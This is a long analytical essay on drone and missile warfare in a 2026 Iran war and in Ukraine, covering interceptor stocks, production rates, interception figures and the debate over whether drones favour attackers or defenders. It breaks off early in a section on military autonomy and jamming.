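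In May the head of US Central Command told Congress that American, Israeli and Arab defenders had together intercepted more than 6,000 attack drones and 1,500 ballistic missiles, according to TWZ's *Army Downed More Than 1,400 Iranian Missiles And Drones During Epic Fury*. He gave no separate figures for Israel or any other country.

The early drop in Iranian launches probably prevented a shortage of interceptors in the Gulf. The analyst Fabian Hoffmann estimated in early March that the UAE had already used about 40 percent of its interceptors, according to Hvylya. At the pace of the first days, the rest would have been gone within roughly another week. Hoffmann didn't think the Gulf states were close to running out, and they weren't, with Iran firing so much less.

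Israel said that by the sixteenth day the bombing had disabled 70 percent of Iran's ballistic missile launchers. CSIS suggests that the drop in Iranian fire may also have occurred because strikes on Iran's leaders had disrupted its chain of command, and because Iran was saving weapons and hiding its remaining launchers. If the bombing caused the drop, attacking launchers is a good way to protect a stock of interceptors. If Iran was rationing, it could have increased its fire again when it chose to. After three weeks of war, CSIS noted that it was unclear how many missiles and drones Iran still had.

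### LUCAS, the American copy of the Shahed

The LUCAS drone, which American forces first used in the opening strikes on Iran, costs about $35,000, about the same as the Shahed it copies. CSIS puts its range at about 500 miles (800 km) and its warhead at 40 pounds. A standard Shahed carries a warhead nearly three times as heavy and can fly more than twice as far.

The United States had too few LUCAS drones to match the salvos that Iran fired in this war or that Russia fires at Ukraine. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the 39 days. At first, a large share of the weapons they used were long-range missiles. Once they had destroyed enough of Iran's air defenses to fly over the country fairly safely, they switched mostly to ordinary bombs with guidance kits.

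A stealthy JASSM cruise missile delivers 1,000 pounds of payload for $2.6 million. Twenty-five LUCAS drones deliver the same weight for $875,000, if they all arrive. A guided bomb does it for less than $100,000, but a pilot has to fly much closer to the target. LUCAS therefore makes most sense early in a war, or for a country that can't win control of the air. It also can't replace a 1,000-pound bomb against a bunker, because 25 small explosions don't have the same effect as one large one. Its debut is better evidence that the Pentagon can buy a cheap drone quickly than that the drone is effective.

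### What got through

On 2 March the UAE said it had intercepted 645 of 689 drones and that the other 44 had fallen on its territory, according to Al Jundi's *UAE's air defences successfully intercept 9 ballistic missiles, 6 cruise missiles*. It also said it had destroyed 161 of 174 ballistic missiles and that the other 13 had fallen into the sea. A later count carried by Hit 96.7 lists 1,385 of 1,475 drones as intercepted and the other 90 as reaching the ground. The drone interception rate is 94 percent in both counts.

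After 9 March the UAE stopped reporting detected and intercepted drones separately, according to CSIS. Many later reports, including The National's *US and Iran agree to conditional ceasefire* (2026), give 2,256 as the number of drones intercepted, but Axios' *Israel sent "Iron Dome" system and troops to UAE during Iran war* (2026) gives almost the same number as the total that Iran fired. Both can be right only if nearly every drone was intercepted. If 6 percent kept landing, as in the first days, about 140 drones would have landed in the UAE by the ceasefire.

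Fainberg and Fadlon, in *The UAE's First Sustained Air Defense Stress Test*, put the UAE's interception rates consistently above 95 percent for both drones and ballistic missiles, but warn that censorship makes this hard to verify. JINSA's *The Eroding Shield* (2026) puts the combined rate for American, Israeli and Arab defenses at over 90 percent, and CSIS cites Gulf reports of 80 to 90 percent. These rates are about as good as Ukraine's, though Ukraine faced far more drones in total with much worse equipment.

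Near the end of the first phase, 13 people had been killed and 217 injured in the UAE, according to GDN Online. Successful interceptions caused some of the damage. On the last day, falling debris set fires at the Habshan gas complex, injured three people and forced the plant to suspend operations. Off Qatar, defenders stopped two of three cruise missiles, and the third hit an oil tanker, according to Janes.

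Horowitz and Kahn report that a single drone attack killed six American service members in the first days of the war, and that Iran's attacks also destroyed American radars.

Losing a radar can matter more than losing interceptors, most clearly for THAAD, an American system that stops ballistic missiles near the edge of the atmosphere. A THAAD battery has six launchers with eight interceptors each, but only one radar. Each interceptor costs about $12 million, so a drone that wrecks the radar leaves about $576 million of missiles without the data they need. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the United States has only 13 of these radars, and replacing one probably takes longer than building missiles. Iran may have damaged or destroyed several of them, according to CSIS, and the United States may have taken parts from South Korea to fill the gaps. The formula for days of defense includes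 only interceptors, so it doesn't account for the loss of a radar.

### What shot the drones down

Patriot missiles stopped few of the drones in the war, although popular accounts often compare a $35,000 drone with a $4 million Patriot. CSIS finds that American forces rarely used Patriots or the Navy's SM-6 missiles against cheap drones, but the Gulf states may have done so in the first days.

Aircraft shot down many of the drones. The UAE used F-16 and Mirage fighters, and sent Apache helicopters after Shaheds. The National (2026) reported that British Typhoons and F-35s shot down others. Pilots used guns, air-to-air missiles and APKWS, a laser-guided rocket that American fighters had already used against the Houthis. On the ground, defenders had short-range missiles, jammers, Coyote and Roadrunner interceptors, and a land version of the Navy's Phalanx gun, which is dangerous to use in a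 city because its rounds fall back to the ground. Israel also sent the UAE an Iron Dome battery and soldiers to operate it.

How much each weapon contributed is unclear. The US Army said it had stopped over 1,200 missiles and drones, about 16 percent of the allied total, but Central Command wouldn't tell TWZ how many the Navy and Air Force had stopped.

Shooting down drones from fighters was still expensive, but it didn't use up the interceptors that could stop ballistic missiles. An AMRAAM, the radar-guided missile that American fighters carry, costs about $1 million, or 29 times as much as a $35,000 drone. CSIS thinks firing one is better than letting a drone through, but doesn't consider this a long-term solution. It does describe American stocks of air-to-air missiles as abundant.

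### Where the Patriots went

The United States fired between 1,060 and 1,430 Patriot interceptors in the 39 days, according to a CSIS estimate reported by Fox News. That is 27 to 37 a day. Lockheed Martin built about 600 in 2025, or 1.6 a day, and around half of its output goes to other countries.

Ballistic missiles can account for most of this. Firing one Patriot at each of the 6,000 drones would have taken ten years of production at the 2025 rate and well over twice what the United States owned. Ukraine's defense ministry estimated that defenders in the Middle East had fired 800 Patriots by the third day, and The Economist's *$6m fireworks* finds this plausible. Iran had launched about 500 ballistic missiles by the fourth day. That is 1.6 Patriots per ballistic missile, or somewhat more excluding the missiles that Israel's own systems and THAAD handled. Crews usually fire two or three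 at each target, which leaves few Patriots that could have been fired at drones.

If the Ukrainian air force officer who complained of eight Patriots fired at one target was right, some crews wasted Patriots. Drones can also increase Patriot use even when the Patriots are fired at other targets. Over five days in June, after the ceasefire, Iran sent waves of drones and missiles at three American bases in Jordan to overwhelm their defenses. Some of the missiles could change course suddenly, and stopping them used up scarce Patriots, according to a New York Times investigation summarized by The Jerusalem Post. Crews with little time also tend to fire more interceptors at each target. In July, an Iranian strike in Jordan hit a housing unit and killed three soldiers.

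CSIS's estimates of the American stocks, as TWZ gives them, show the effect:

| Interceptor | Before the war | 8 April | 27 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot | About 2,300 | 1,030 | 759 to 827 |
| THAAD | 452 | 232 to 262 | 234 to 278 |

The slight rise in THAAD numbers after April reflects uncertainty in the estimate, because the United States has received no new THAAD interceptors since August 2023. Actual stocks are classified. CNN reported in August that the United States had used nearly 80 percent of its THAAD interceptors and about half of its Patriots. That is a much larger share of THAAD interceptors than CSIS estimated, but a smaller share of Patriots. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the report "NOT TRUE", according to Stars and Stripes (2026).

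If the wartime use of about 33 Patriots a day had continued, the prewar stock would have lasted 73 days, even if the United States had received every missile Lockheed made. Output of 2,000 a year would have extended that to 84 days. The fall in Iranian launches did far more to preserve the stock than production could have.

Attacks on the Gulf reduced American missile stocks even when Gulf crews fired the interceptors, because the United States resupplied its partners. In March it approved an emergency package worth $8.46 billion for the UAE alone, including THAAD equipment, anti-drone systems and air-to-air missiles.

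In *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories*, CSIS judges that Iran's attacks caused casualties and extensive damage to bases but didn't reduce American and allied operations. It expects low interceptor stocks to force defenders to take more risks, since nothing else works as well against ballistic missiles. The shortage may also have had a political effect. By August there had been no major attacks for several weeks, and TWZ cites media reports that President Trump had turned to economic pressure largely because of worries about ammunition. If those reports are right, Iran gained something from its missiles and drones even when defenders shot them down.

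### Refilling the stocks

Lockheed plans to raise Patriot interceptor output from 600 to 2,000 a year, by 2030 according to CSIS or by 2027 according to Horowitz and Kahn. THAAD output is supposed to rise from 96 to 400 a year. In June Lockheed Martin (2026) announced a seven-year THAAD order worth $35 billion. In July the Army awarded it a Patriot contract worth up to $58.6 billion through fiscal 2032, Army Times (2026) reported. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon moves to triple Patriot, quadruple THAAD interceptor production*, describes further agreements in August to expand both lines.

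Late in 2026, most of the money was still in unfilled orders. Lockheed's Patriot and THAAD production was accelerating in the third quarter, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Lockheed Martin Q3 2026* (2026), and the Patriot contract had pushed the company's backlog to a record $292 billion. But THAAD deliveries to American forces aren't due to resume until April 2027. In November the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found that the Pentagon had no overall plan linking production and funding to its needs, and no office in charge of rebuilding the stocks, according to Al-Monitor's *Pentagon lacks unified plan to rebuild stockpiles drained by Iran war* (2026).

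CSIS estimated in July that the United States was about 1,500 Patriot interceptors short of its prewar stock. If it keeps half of what Lockheed makes, closing that gap would take five years if Lockheed makes 600 a year, or 18 months if it makes 2,000. In May CSIS expected the stocks to recover by 2029, according to Axios' *Iran war drives multi-year missile defense gap* (2026), but that forecast assumed the fighting wouldn't resume, and it did. General Randy George, then the Army's chief of staff, had warned before the war that the shortage would last into 2030, according to CBS News' *Ousted general warned of years-long missile defense shortage before Iran war*. CSIS considers even the prewar stock too small for a war with China.

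Russia's stated aim of 1,000 Geran-2 drones a day would in two days match the number of Patriot interceptors Lockheed plans to build in a year, though Russia's night attacks in November used only about 214 drones a day. Patriots are mainly for ballistic missiles, so those are the better comparison. Iran fired at least 1,500 ballistic missiles in 39 days, two and a half times the number of Patriots Lockheed built in 2025. If each missile takes two interceptors, stopping them all would use five years of production at the 2025 rate, and the Gulf would have had this problem even if it had used cheap interceptors against every drone.

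The cheaper Patriot missile, the ACE, could help a little if it were used against aircraft and cruise missiles, because that would save the better missiles for ballistic ones. It has a simpler motor and a fragmentation warhead, whereas the current missile has to hit its target directly. *Lockheed eyes fresh PAC-3 interceptor production options for Ukraine, Europe* (Sprenger, 2026) reports that Lockheed intends the ACE for less sophisticated threats.

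### Ukraine's help and Ukraine's shortage

Ukraine had more experience shooting down Shaheds than anyone else, and the United States and the Gulf states asked for its help. The first Ukrainian advisers reached the Gulf within days. Fainberg and Fadlon report that Ukraine sent 201 advisers to the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar in March.

Ukraine could also offer interceptor drones, which its factories were by then mass-producing. Just Security's *How Ukraine Became a Drone Superpower* describes a two-person crew that shot down 23 Shaheds in a single engagement that month. It also reports that Ukraine has agreed to supply Gulf states with a complete air defense package, including interceptors, electronic warfare and sea drones. Ukraine offers customers the designs and engineering help to build and modify the drones themselves, so that they can respond when an enemy changes its own, as Russia did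 with jet-powered drones that soon outran Ukraine's first interceptors.

Ukrainian interceptor drones seem to have come too late to do much in the first phase of the war. CSIS doesn't list them among the weapons that stopped Iran's drones. Buyers also need sensors and trained pilots to use them. Supply could become a problem, because almost 89 percent of Ukraine's drone makers depend on Chinese parts.

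None of this gave Ukraine the Patriot missiles it needed most. Unlike Ukraine's interceptor drones, Patriots can stop ballistic missiles, but defenders in the Gulf were using them up. President Zelenskyy said on 5 March that defenders in the Middle East had fired more Patriots in three days than Ukraine had since 2022. The Economist found the two totals comparable, even when it included Ukraine's older Patriot missiles.

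Just Security gives a much higher figure for Ukraine, about 700 of the advanced PAC-3 missiles in four winter months. This is hard to believe, because CSIS says Ukraine has received just over 600 Patriot missiles in the whole war, and The Economist's comparison implies that Ukraine had fired about 400 PAC-3s at most. But even a few hundred a year is a large share of Lockheed's output.

In May Zelenskyy wrote to Trump urgently asking for more interceptors. Ukrainian leaders said over the summer that the Trump administration had promised them a license to build Patriots, but American officials had not decided by mid-October. Lockheed is willing to discuss a license and would probably start with the ACE. Jason Reynolds, who runs the company's missile defense division, told Sprenger that the first question is whether a factory could survive in a war zone. Lockheed is therefore considering production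 in a safer country nearby. Germany is among the countries that have offered to host a factory. Poland, which borders Ukraine and has also bought Patriots, learned in October that its interceptors would arrive late.

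## Small drones on the front line: whether attacker or defender gains

Patriots and interceptor drones protect cities, bases and power stations, while soldiers at the front in Ukraine mostly face the much cheaper FPV drones. Both armies use thousands of drones a day, which makes it hard for either to move. That should help the defender, and since 2023 it mostly has. But Russia gained ground in 2025 and Ukraine won some back in 2026, in each case partly by using drones against the other side's drone crews and supplies.

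### How a kill zone forms

Small reconnaissance drones watch the ground near the front in shifts, with gaps mainly in bad weather. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, an Australian Army study based partly on interviews with Ukrainian soldiers, reports that these and other drones supply 86 percent of the targeting data Ukrainian commanders receive. Watling (2025), in *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, considers this constant observation the most transformative part of the war, ahead of any weapon.

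An FPV crew, a bomber drone or a howitzer can attack a vehicle within minutes of someone spotting it. Jajcay (2025), in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, describes six months on a Ukrainian FPV team whose strikes took about 15 minutes from request to impact in good conditions. A well-trained mortar crew could hit a target in under five minutes.

An attacker has to bring its troops together to outnumber the defenders at one point on the front, but the defenders' drone crews in neighboring sectors can help there without moving. If crews launch from 5 km behind the line and their drones can fly 10 km, crews along about 17 km of front can reach the same point on it. If the drones can fly 20 km, crews along about 39 km can.

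Drones also attack the roads behind the front. Bomber drones, which are larger multirotors that usually fly at night, drop mines and spikes on supply routes, and FPV crews then attack anything still moving there. An FPV drone on a fiber-optic cable can land beside a road and wait hours for a truck. Watling notes that an army can isolate a position without stopping all movement, if the enemy loses as many soldiers replacing the troops there as it gets through.

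The danger of the roads affects how long soldiers stay in their positions. Suppose a soldier has a chance $p$ of being hit on each trip in or out, a chance $d$ of being hit on each day in the position, and a tour of $T$ days. Then

$$\text{average daily risk} \approx d + \frac{2p}{T}$$

If each trip to or from the front carries a 10 percent risk and each day in position carries a 0.5 percent risk, the average is about 2.5 percent a day on a 10-day tour and 0.7 percent on a 100-day tour. This may be one reason some Ukrainian infantry have stayed at the front for 200 days, though a shortage of replacements is another. Holding ground is also safer than attacking because defenders in a covered dugout rarely have to make the trip, while attackers must keep crossing open ground.

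Both armies have therefore spread out. On an active part of the front, a square kilometer typically contains fewer than 200 soldiers, and only 10 to 30 of them are infantry on the line at any moment, according to the Hoover Institution. Ground robots and bomber drones carry many of their supplies, and Ukraine hangs nets over important roads to catch FPV drones.

### How deep the zone is

Rob Lee, a former US Marine who studies Russia's military and often visits the front, says in ChinaTalk's *Ukraine's Drone War* that FPV drones were immature in early 2023 and that crews had too few radio channels to fly many of them close together. The zone that drones can strike has since become much deeper. By the spring of 2026, Ukrainian drones were hitting targets 30 to 100 km behind the front, according to Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn in *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum*.

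The published depths measure different things, so they overstate how quickly the zone has grown:

| Period | Depth | What it describes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 3 km either side of Ukraine's forward positions | Where most FPV kills happen | Watling |
| August 2025 | About 15 km across | Ground where both sides' troops are in contact | Watling |
| August 2025 | About 30 km | Belt in which Ukraine can systematically attack Russian forces | Watling |
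| 2026 | 20 to 50 km | "Kill zone" | Hoover Institution |
| Spring 2026 | 30 to 100 km behind the front | Reach of Ukraine's medium-range strikes | Horowitz and colleagues |

The danger is much greater near the line than at the edge of the zone. The Hoover Institution reports that Ukraine uses 9,000 drones a day. The front is roughly 1,200 km long, so spread evenly over a strip 6 km wide, those drones would average slightly more than one per square kilometer a day. Over a strip 40 km wide, they would average about one per square kilometer every five days. A truck 30 km back is in less danger than a soldier 2 km back, although it has to use roads that the enemy knows.

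### Evidence that drones help the defender

Russia has been the main attacker since late 2023 and has advanced slowly. CSIS estimated in January 2026 that Russia's most prominent offensives since early 2024 had advanced an average of 15 to 70 meters a day. At 70 meters a day, an army needs 14 months to advance 30 km. The defenders' drone crews fall back as the army advances, so it stays in the kill zone. Lee said in October 2025 that the last real breakthrough by either side was Ukraine's surprise attack on Russia's Kursk region in August 2024.

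However, a slow advance is weak evidence about the effect of drones in particular. Minefields and fortifications had already helped stop Ukraine's offensive in summer 2023, when artillery caused most of the casualties. Advances have also become harder to measure. Lee describes soldiers walking 10 km past the supposed front line, and Russian troops using a drone to drop a flag to make their commanders think they have captured a place.

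Tanks have become rare near the front. Watling reports that Ukrainian reconnaissance found only 23 Russian tanks within 70 km of the front between 1 and 24 August 2025, compared with 470 in the southern sector alone in May 2023. Crews may have hidden some tanks better by 2025, and the counts measure tanks in use rather than losses. Russia has since brought tanks back for deliberate attacks.

Molloy attributes 60 to 70 percent of Russian equipment losses to small drones, but that figure includes damaged equipment as well as destroyed equipment. Ukrainian analysts told Watling that drones had destroyed only about half as many Russian artillery pieces as Ukraine publicly claimed, because Russia had recovered and repaired many of the rest.

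The most common estimate is that drones cause about 80 percent of casualties. Lee asked more than 15 Ukrainian battalion and brigade commanders, or their intelligence officers, and most often heard that figure, with answers ranging from 75 to 95 percent. One brigade commander thought artillery had caused 90 percent in the summer of 2023. Lee considers 80 percent a decent estimate but notes that these officers don't see every casualty, such as those from long-range rockets. The Spectator's *The drone delusion* (2026) gives 96 percent for March 2026, or 33,600 of 35,000 Russian casualties. The figure comes from Ukraine's General Staff, which can count drone strikes recorded on video more easily than shells that land in a wood.

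Drones' share of casualties also depends on other weapons. Artillery destroys the trees that hide soldiers, or forces soldiers out of open fields and into tree lines where drones have laid mines. If a shell drives a soldier out of cover and a drone then kills him, the kill counts as the drone's. Russia's tactic of sending soldiers forward one or two at a time increases the share too, because nobody fires artillery at so few if a drone is available. In Kursk, where North Korean troops attacked in large groups, Ukrainian artillery inflicted heavy casualties once it could fire freely.

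Even an accurate figure for drones' share of losses wouldn't show whether attackers or defenders benefit. If Ukraine had replaced each shell with a drone that did the same job, that share would have risen from almost nothing to 80 percent, but attacks would have been no harder. A better measure would be how many soldiers an attacker loses for each square kilometer it takes.

### What a $500 drone destroys

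Jajcay kept statistics on his team's flights in 2024 and 2025. In 43 percent of them, the drone reached the right target and exploded. Russian jamming brought down 31 percent, and about 10 percent hit the target but the warhead failed. Ukraine's own jamming and interference from other drones each accounted for about 3 percent. The success rate falls to between 20 and 30 percent if it includes missions the team had to decline, for example because of weather. A quarter of the drones had faults that prevented them from taking off.

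Each FPV drone flight cost $500 and 43 percent succeeded, so each hit cost about $1,160. Most of the targets had already been hit by a mortar or a munition dropped from a reusable drone, either of which costs less than $100 a shot. Less than a tenth of the missions achieved something only an FPV drone could have done. These results come from one team, which had no fiber-optic drones, and they partly reflect commanders' decisions to order flights when they knew Russian jammers were probably on.

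National figures suggest that the team wasn't unusual. Ukraine used more than 200,000 drones a month in 2025, according to Molloy, or at least 2.4 million in the year. It officially counted nearly 820,000 drone strikes confirmed on video, about one for every three drones, and some 240,000 Russian soldiers killed or seriously wounded in them, about one for every ten drones. Both ratios are rough, because a bomber drone can make many strikes and some drones were only for reconnaissance.

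Estimates of production vary more. Molloy reports that Ukraine made 4.5 million FPV drones in 2025, up from about 5,000 in 2022. Horowitz and colleagues give 4 million for drones of all kinds in 2025 and expect 5 to 6 million in 2026. The Hoover Institution gives 10 million a year, but it also reports that 9,000 are used per day, which is only 3.3 million a year. Ten million is probably closer to what the factories could make with enough funding.

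A $500 drone can destroy a $5 million tank by flying through an open hatch, but Jajcay calls such strikes rare. Russia has also covered its vehicles in metal screens, rubber and other protection. Disabling one of these heavily modified vehicles takes an average of 10 to 15 FPV drones, according to Ukrainian special operators' data seen by a Small Wars Journal contributor. Watling considers suitably modified armor even tougher, writing that it can survive 10 to 15 hits with repairable damage. If 43 percent of drones hit, 15 hits take about 35 drones, which cost $17,500.

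Lee describes an extreme case from May 2025, when a Ukrainian brigade used more than 60 FPV drones against two especially well-protected tanks. The first tank stopped only because its gearbox exploded.

A $5 million tank is still worth 286 times as much as $17,500 of drones. Many of the old tanks that Russia has taken out of storage are worth far less, but even a $500,000 tank would be worth 29 times as much as the drones. The comparison gives the wrong ratio, but it is right that the side using the drones gets the better deal.

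The number of drones needed matters mostly because they all have to reach the tank before it finishes its approach. Suppose a tank drives 5 km under observation at 20 km/h, which takes 15 minutes. An FPV crew that can attack once every five minutes gets three attempts, so using 35 drones takes 12 crews, or 48 people at four to a crew. Jajcay's team shared a handful of radio frequencies with as many as a dozen other teams and sometimes waited half an hour for one. Five such tanks attacking together would saturate the defense, as massed Shaheds do, because the defenders would run out of pilots and frequencies long before they ran out of drones.

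Ukraine also relies on mines, artillery and antitank missiles. Lee reports that American shoulder-fired Javelin missiles played a big part in stopping Russian armor in Kursk. Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, calculates that the price of one Javelin buys more than 130 FPV drones, which would achieve 13 times as much as the missile even if only one in ten succeeded. If each tank took 35 drones to stop, they would stop fewer than four tanks, but they would still be better value than the Javelin if there were time to use them all.

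### How attackers still gain ground

Russia mostly stopped sending large formations forward and began infiltrating soldiers in groups of two to five. Watling describes how they walk under sheets that block their body heat, with a radio around the neck and a flashlight hanging between their legs so they can see their feet. A command post follows them by drone and tells them where to go. The soldiers hide near Ukrainian positions, sometimes for days, until enough of them have gathered to disrupt the defenders' supplies. In bad weather, when fewer drones can fly, more soldiers rush forward on motorcycles, buggies and occasionally armored vehicles.

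Infiltrating soldiers also help Russia find Ukraine's drone crews, because Ukraine has to use many of its drones to search for the infiltrators. Russia then attacks the crews with artillery, glide bombs and fiber-optic drones. The surviving pilots have to work from further back, so their drones can't reach as far past the front. An FPV pilot can't move while flying, and reconnaissance teams have up to 1.5 tonnes of equipment, so neither can escape quickly.

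Russia also used drones against Ukrainian supply roads. In *Russian Drone Innovations are Likely Achieving Effects of Battlefield Air Interdiction* (August 2025), the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, judged that drones were probably achieving some of the effects of air interdiction, which means attacking the area just behind a front to influence the fighting at the front. The institute said this helped Russian forces advance on important towns, and that neither side had been able to achieve these effects with crewed aircraft because of the other's air defenses.

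By the end of 2025, some observers thought Russia was ahead, including Kirichenko (2025) in *Russia has learned from Ukraine and is now winning the drone war*. Front-line leaders quoted in CSIS's *Seven Contemporary Insights on the State of the Ukraine War* said Russia had a slight lead in drone innovation, partly because it was the first to use fiber-optic drones.

Ukraine was also short of infantry in 2025, so Russia's gains that year don't show that drones had begun to favor attackers in general. A shortage of infantry leaves gaps between positions, which make infiltration much easier. Ukraine's defense minister said that around 200,000 soldiers were absent without leave in January 2026, according to the Atlantic Council's *Ukraine is leading a military revolution but needs more Western support*. Russia's gains also came with heavy casualties. Small Wars Journal's *The Dispersion Paradox*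 (2026) cites a Ukrainian estimate of about 1,200 Russians killed and wounded per day in December 2025, even though Russia was by then attacking in groups of four to six.

Some Ukrainian units have found a way to attack with fewer losses. Watling describes operations of five to ten days in which they map the enemy's guns, jammers and drone pilots, destroy as many as they can, and mine the roads. FPV drones then keep the defenders from moving. The assault itself relies on jamming, artillery and armored vehicles, preferably in bad weather, because jamming and weather affect drones much more than they affect shells. Two Ukrainian commanders estimate that successful attacks using these methods lose 5 to 10 percent of the force, compared with up to 50 percent in failed attacks that don't use them. But comparing successful attacks with failed ones would make almost any method look good.

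In 2026 Ukraine disrupted Russia's supply lines with drones, as Russia had earlier disrupted Ukraine's. Ukraine's medium-range drones attacked radars, jammers, command posts and trucks 30 to 100 km behind the front, and some roads that Russia had used since 2022 became impassable. Horowitz and colleagues report that Ukraine retook about 200 square kilometers (78 square miles) in five days in February and continued to make small gains that spring. They attribute this largely to drones. Ukraine also restricted Russia's use of Starlink in February, which probably helped by disrupting Russian communications.

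By the summer, Kirichenko, in *From Moscow to Crimea, Ukraine is winning the drone war against Russia*, thought the advantage had shifted to Ukraine. Ukraine retook only about 0.03 percent of the country in February, so although the side advancing had changed, fast offensives had not returned. The Atlantic Council expected Russia to respond to the attacks on its trucks, which would force Ukraine to adapt its drones again.

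In both years, the side that gained ground used drones to cut off the defenders before its infantry reached them. Defenders spend less time in the open than attackers, but they still need food, ammunition and replacements. Drones seem to favor the defender while both sides' drone crews are working normally. If one side drives the other's crews back, it can watch the front and supply its own troops while the enemy can't, and attacking becomes much easier.

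### Revolution or evolution

Zagorodnyuk argues that the war in Ukraine is a revolution in military affairs, meaning that new technology has made established ways of fighting unreliable and armies that still use them can no longer compete. Drones have done this, in his view, because an army that gathers its forces for a large attack now usually suffers heavy losses before reaching the enemy. He excludes railways and the telegraph because they transformed supply and command but mostly didn't change the basic way battles were fought. Earlier revolutions generally helped attackers, but he thinks drones favor defenders, at least for now.

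Stephen Biddle, whose theory of cover and dispersion Calcara and colleagues adapted for Nagorno-Karabakh, sees gradual change in warfare rather than a revolution. In Military Times' *Why new tech hasn't revolutionized warfare in Ukraine* (2023), he points out that Russia and Ukraine had each lost over half of their original tanks in a year and a half, while Germany lost 113 percent of its starting number in 1943 alone, and few people concluded then that the tank was obsolete. Biddle also estimates that Ukrainian artillery, using drones to find targets, caused about eight Russian casualties per hundred rounds, compared with three in the Second World War and two in the First. He sees this as continuing a long, nearly linear trend.

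Three data points can't establish much of a trend, and the latest depends on Ukraine's estimate of Russian casualties and on an assumption that artillery caused 85 percent of them. More importantly, Biddle was writing in August 2023, before FPV drones became the main cause of death, so his data can't show whether those drones changed the war. His explanation has held up better. Both armies have since spread out and hidden to an extreme degree, as his theory would predict. The armies of 1918 used dispersion and cover to make attacks work again, but in Ukraine these methods have mostly allowed soldiers to survive and advance in tiny groups.

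Other skeptics think the drones owe their success to the weaknesses of the armies they face. Salinas and LeVay (2026), in *Is the Age of Drones Really the Age of Poor Maneuver?*, compare drones to medieval cavalry, which they say dominated because the states that had trained disciplined infantry had collapsed. Russia failed to coordinate its tanks, infantry, artillery and aircraft in 2022, and the static war that followed gave drone crews safe places to work from. They argue that an army that moved quickly and had strong air support would drive the crews out, leaving drones deadly but not decisive. Salinas and LeVay had argued for a drone revolution the year before. An article in *Foreign Affairs* likewise emphasizes that neither side controls the air or has managed large-scale maneuver since mid-2023. A contributor to *Small Wars Journal* adds that drones can't hold territory, which is what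 decides wars on land.

Zagorodnyuk would reply that air superiority no longer extends to every altitude, because an air force can drive away enemy jets and still be unable to stop thousands of small drones flying below the treetops. He also rejects the idea that drones are only a poor country's substitute for an air force, though he accepts that Ukraine first turned to them because it lacked one. The skeptics are more convincing about Russia's mistakes in 2022 than about why Ukraine, with different commanders and Western training, also failed to break through in 2023. But Ukraine didn't control the air either, so its failure doesn't refute their argument.

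Davis, a US Army special forces officer, thinks arguing over whether drones favor attack or defense misses the main change, which he calls the "mass effect". An army needs to concentrate its troops to take or defend a position, but on a battlefield full of drones, concentrated troops soon die. Commanders must therefore keep their forces spread out and bring them together only briefly to fight.

Davis bases this partly on equations that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester developed during the First World War. If two equally skilled forces can all shoot at each other, and $A$ attackers defeat $B$ defenders, the number of attackers left is

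$$\sqrt{A^2 - B^2}$$

If 100 attackers fight 60 defenders all at once, they win with 80 left. If they attack in four groups of 25, one after another, all of them die and about 33 defenders survive. Concentration is therefore very valuable, but if drones hit more than 40 of the attackers on the way, the rest arrive outnumbered and lose. Whether to concentrate depends on how many soldiers would be lost on the approach, so Davis wants armies to suppress the enemy's drones first and then concentrate only briefly.

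For weapons that arrive in salvos, such as missiles and drones, Davis uses a different model by the US Navy captain Wayne Hughes. A single salvo can destroy a powerful but concentrated fleet before it fires, so a weaker fleet can win by spreading out and attacking first. Davis uses Hughes's model for the approach and Lanchester's for the assault.

The mass effect explains a lot about both armies' tactics. Even if concentrating troops has become more dangerous for everyone, the danger hurts attackers more because they have to concentrate more often. Defenders can hold a square kilometer with a few dozen infantry and call in drones from neighboring sectors. Davis's argument is most useful for explaining when this advantage disappears. Defenders also have to gather troops to stop a large assault or retake a position, and if the attacker controls the sky just above the battlefield, those troops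 are in as much danger as the attackers would have been.

### What would separate these views

The best test would be an attack by a well-trained army with control of the air against defenders who have as many small drones as Ukraine or Russia. If the attack broke through with acceptable losses, Salinas and LeVay would be right that poor maneuver explains much of the drones' success. If it stalled, Zagorodnyuk's case would be much stronger. No such battle has happened. The United States could fly over much of Iran in 2026 and still couldn't stop every drone, but it wasn't trying to advance on the ground.

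Ukraine's attack on Kursk comes closest to a test of how much drones help the defender. Ukraine's army had failed to break through in the south in 2023, but it succeeded in Kursk, where Russia had few drones. The comparison can't isolate the effect of drones, though, because the Russian defenders there were also poorly trained conscripts, their fortifications weren't part of a coherent defense, and the attack was a surprise.

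Comparing attacks in fog and clear weather could provide better evidence. Fog grounds most drones but has little effect on mines or on artillery aimed at known positions. If attackers in the same sector gain much more ground per casualty in fog, drones must be responsible for much of the difficulty of attacking. If the difference is small, Biddle's emphasis on older weapons and how troops use them looks more plausible. Researchers would need to account for Russia saving some attacks for bad weather, and for fog hiding soldiers from gunners too.

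Testing Davis's idea requires records of how many troops took part in each attack, how long they stayed together, and how many were lost on the approach, in the assault and afterward. If the mass effect is as important as he thinks, losses should rise sharply with the time troops spend close together, for defenders as well as attackers, and should fall when jamming or strikes on pilots suppress the drones. The records would have to include failed attacks, which the 5 to 10 percent loss rate reported by Watling's two commanders leaves out.

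## Why armies want more autonomy, and how much they have

An FPV drone needs a pilot and a working link to that pilot, so both armies in Ukraine jam the links and hunt the pilots. Both also want software that would keep their own drones flying when the link or the pilot is lost. Autonomy ranges from an autopilot that holds a course to a weapon that picks its own target, and armies have so far fielded many more of these autopilots than weapons that pick their own targets.

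Kateryna Bondar interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officials, soldiers and manufacturers for CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in 2025. They shared the goal of taking soldiers out of direct combat, because Russia has many more soldiers, though Ukraine had never written this down as a strategy. Bondar found no system on the battlefield that could pursue a goal by itself in complex and unpredictable conditions, but software had taken over parts of the job for four reasons.

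### Jamming

Russia protects valuable vehicles and guns with portable jammers that work within about 200 to 300 meters, and it has larger equipment that disrupts signals over wide areas. Hills and buildings also block the radio signal, often just as the drone drops toward its target.

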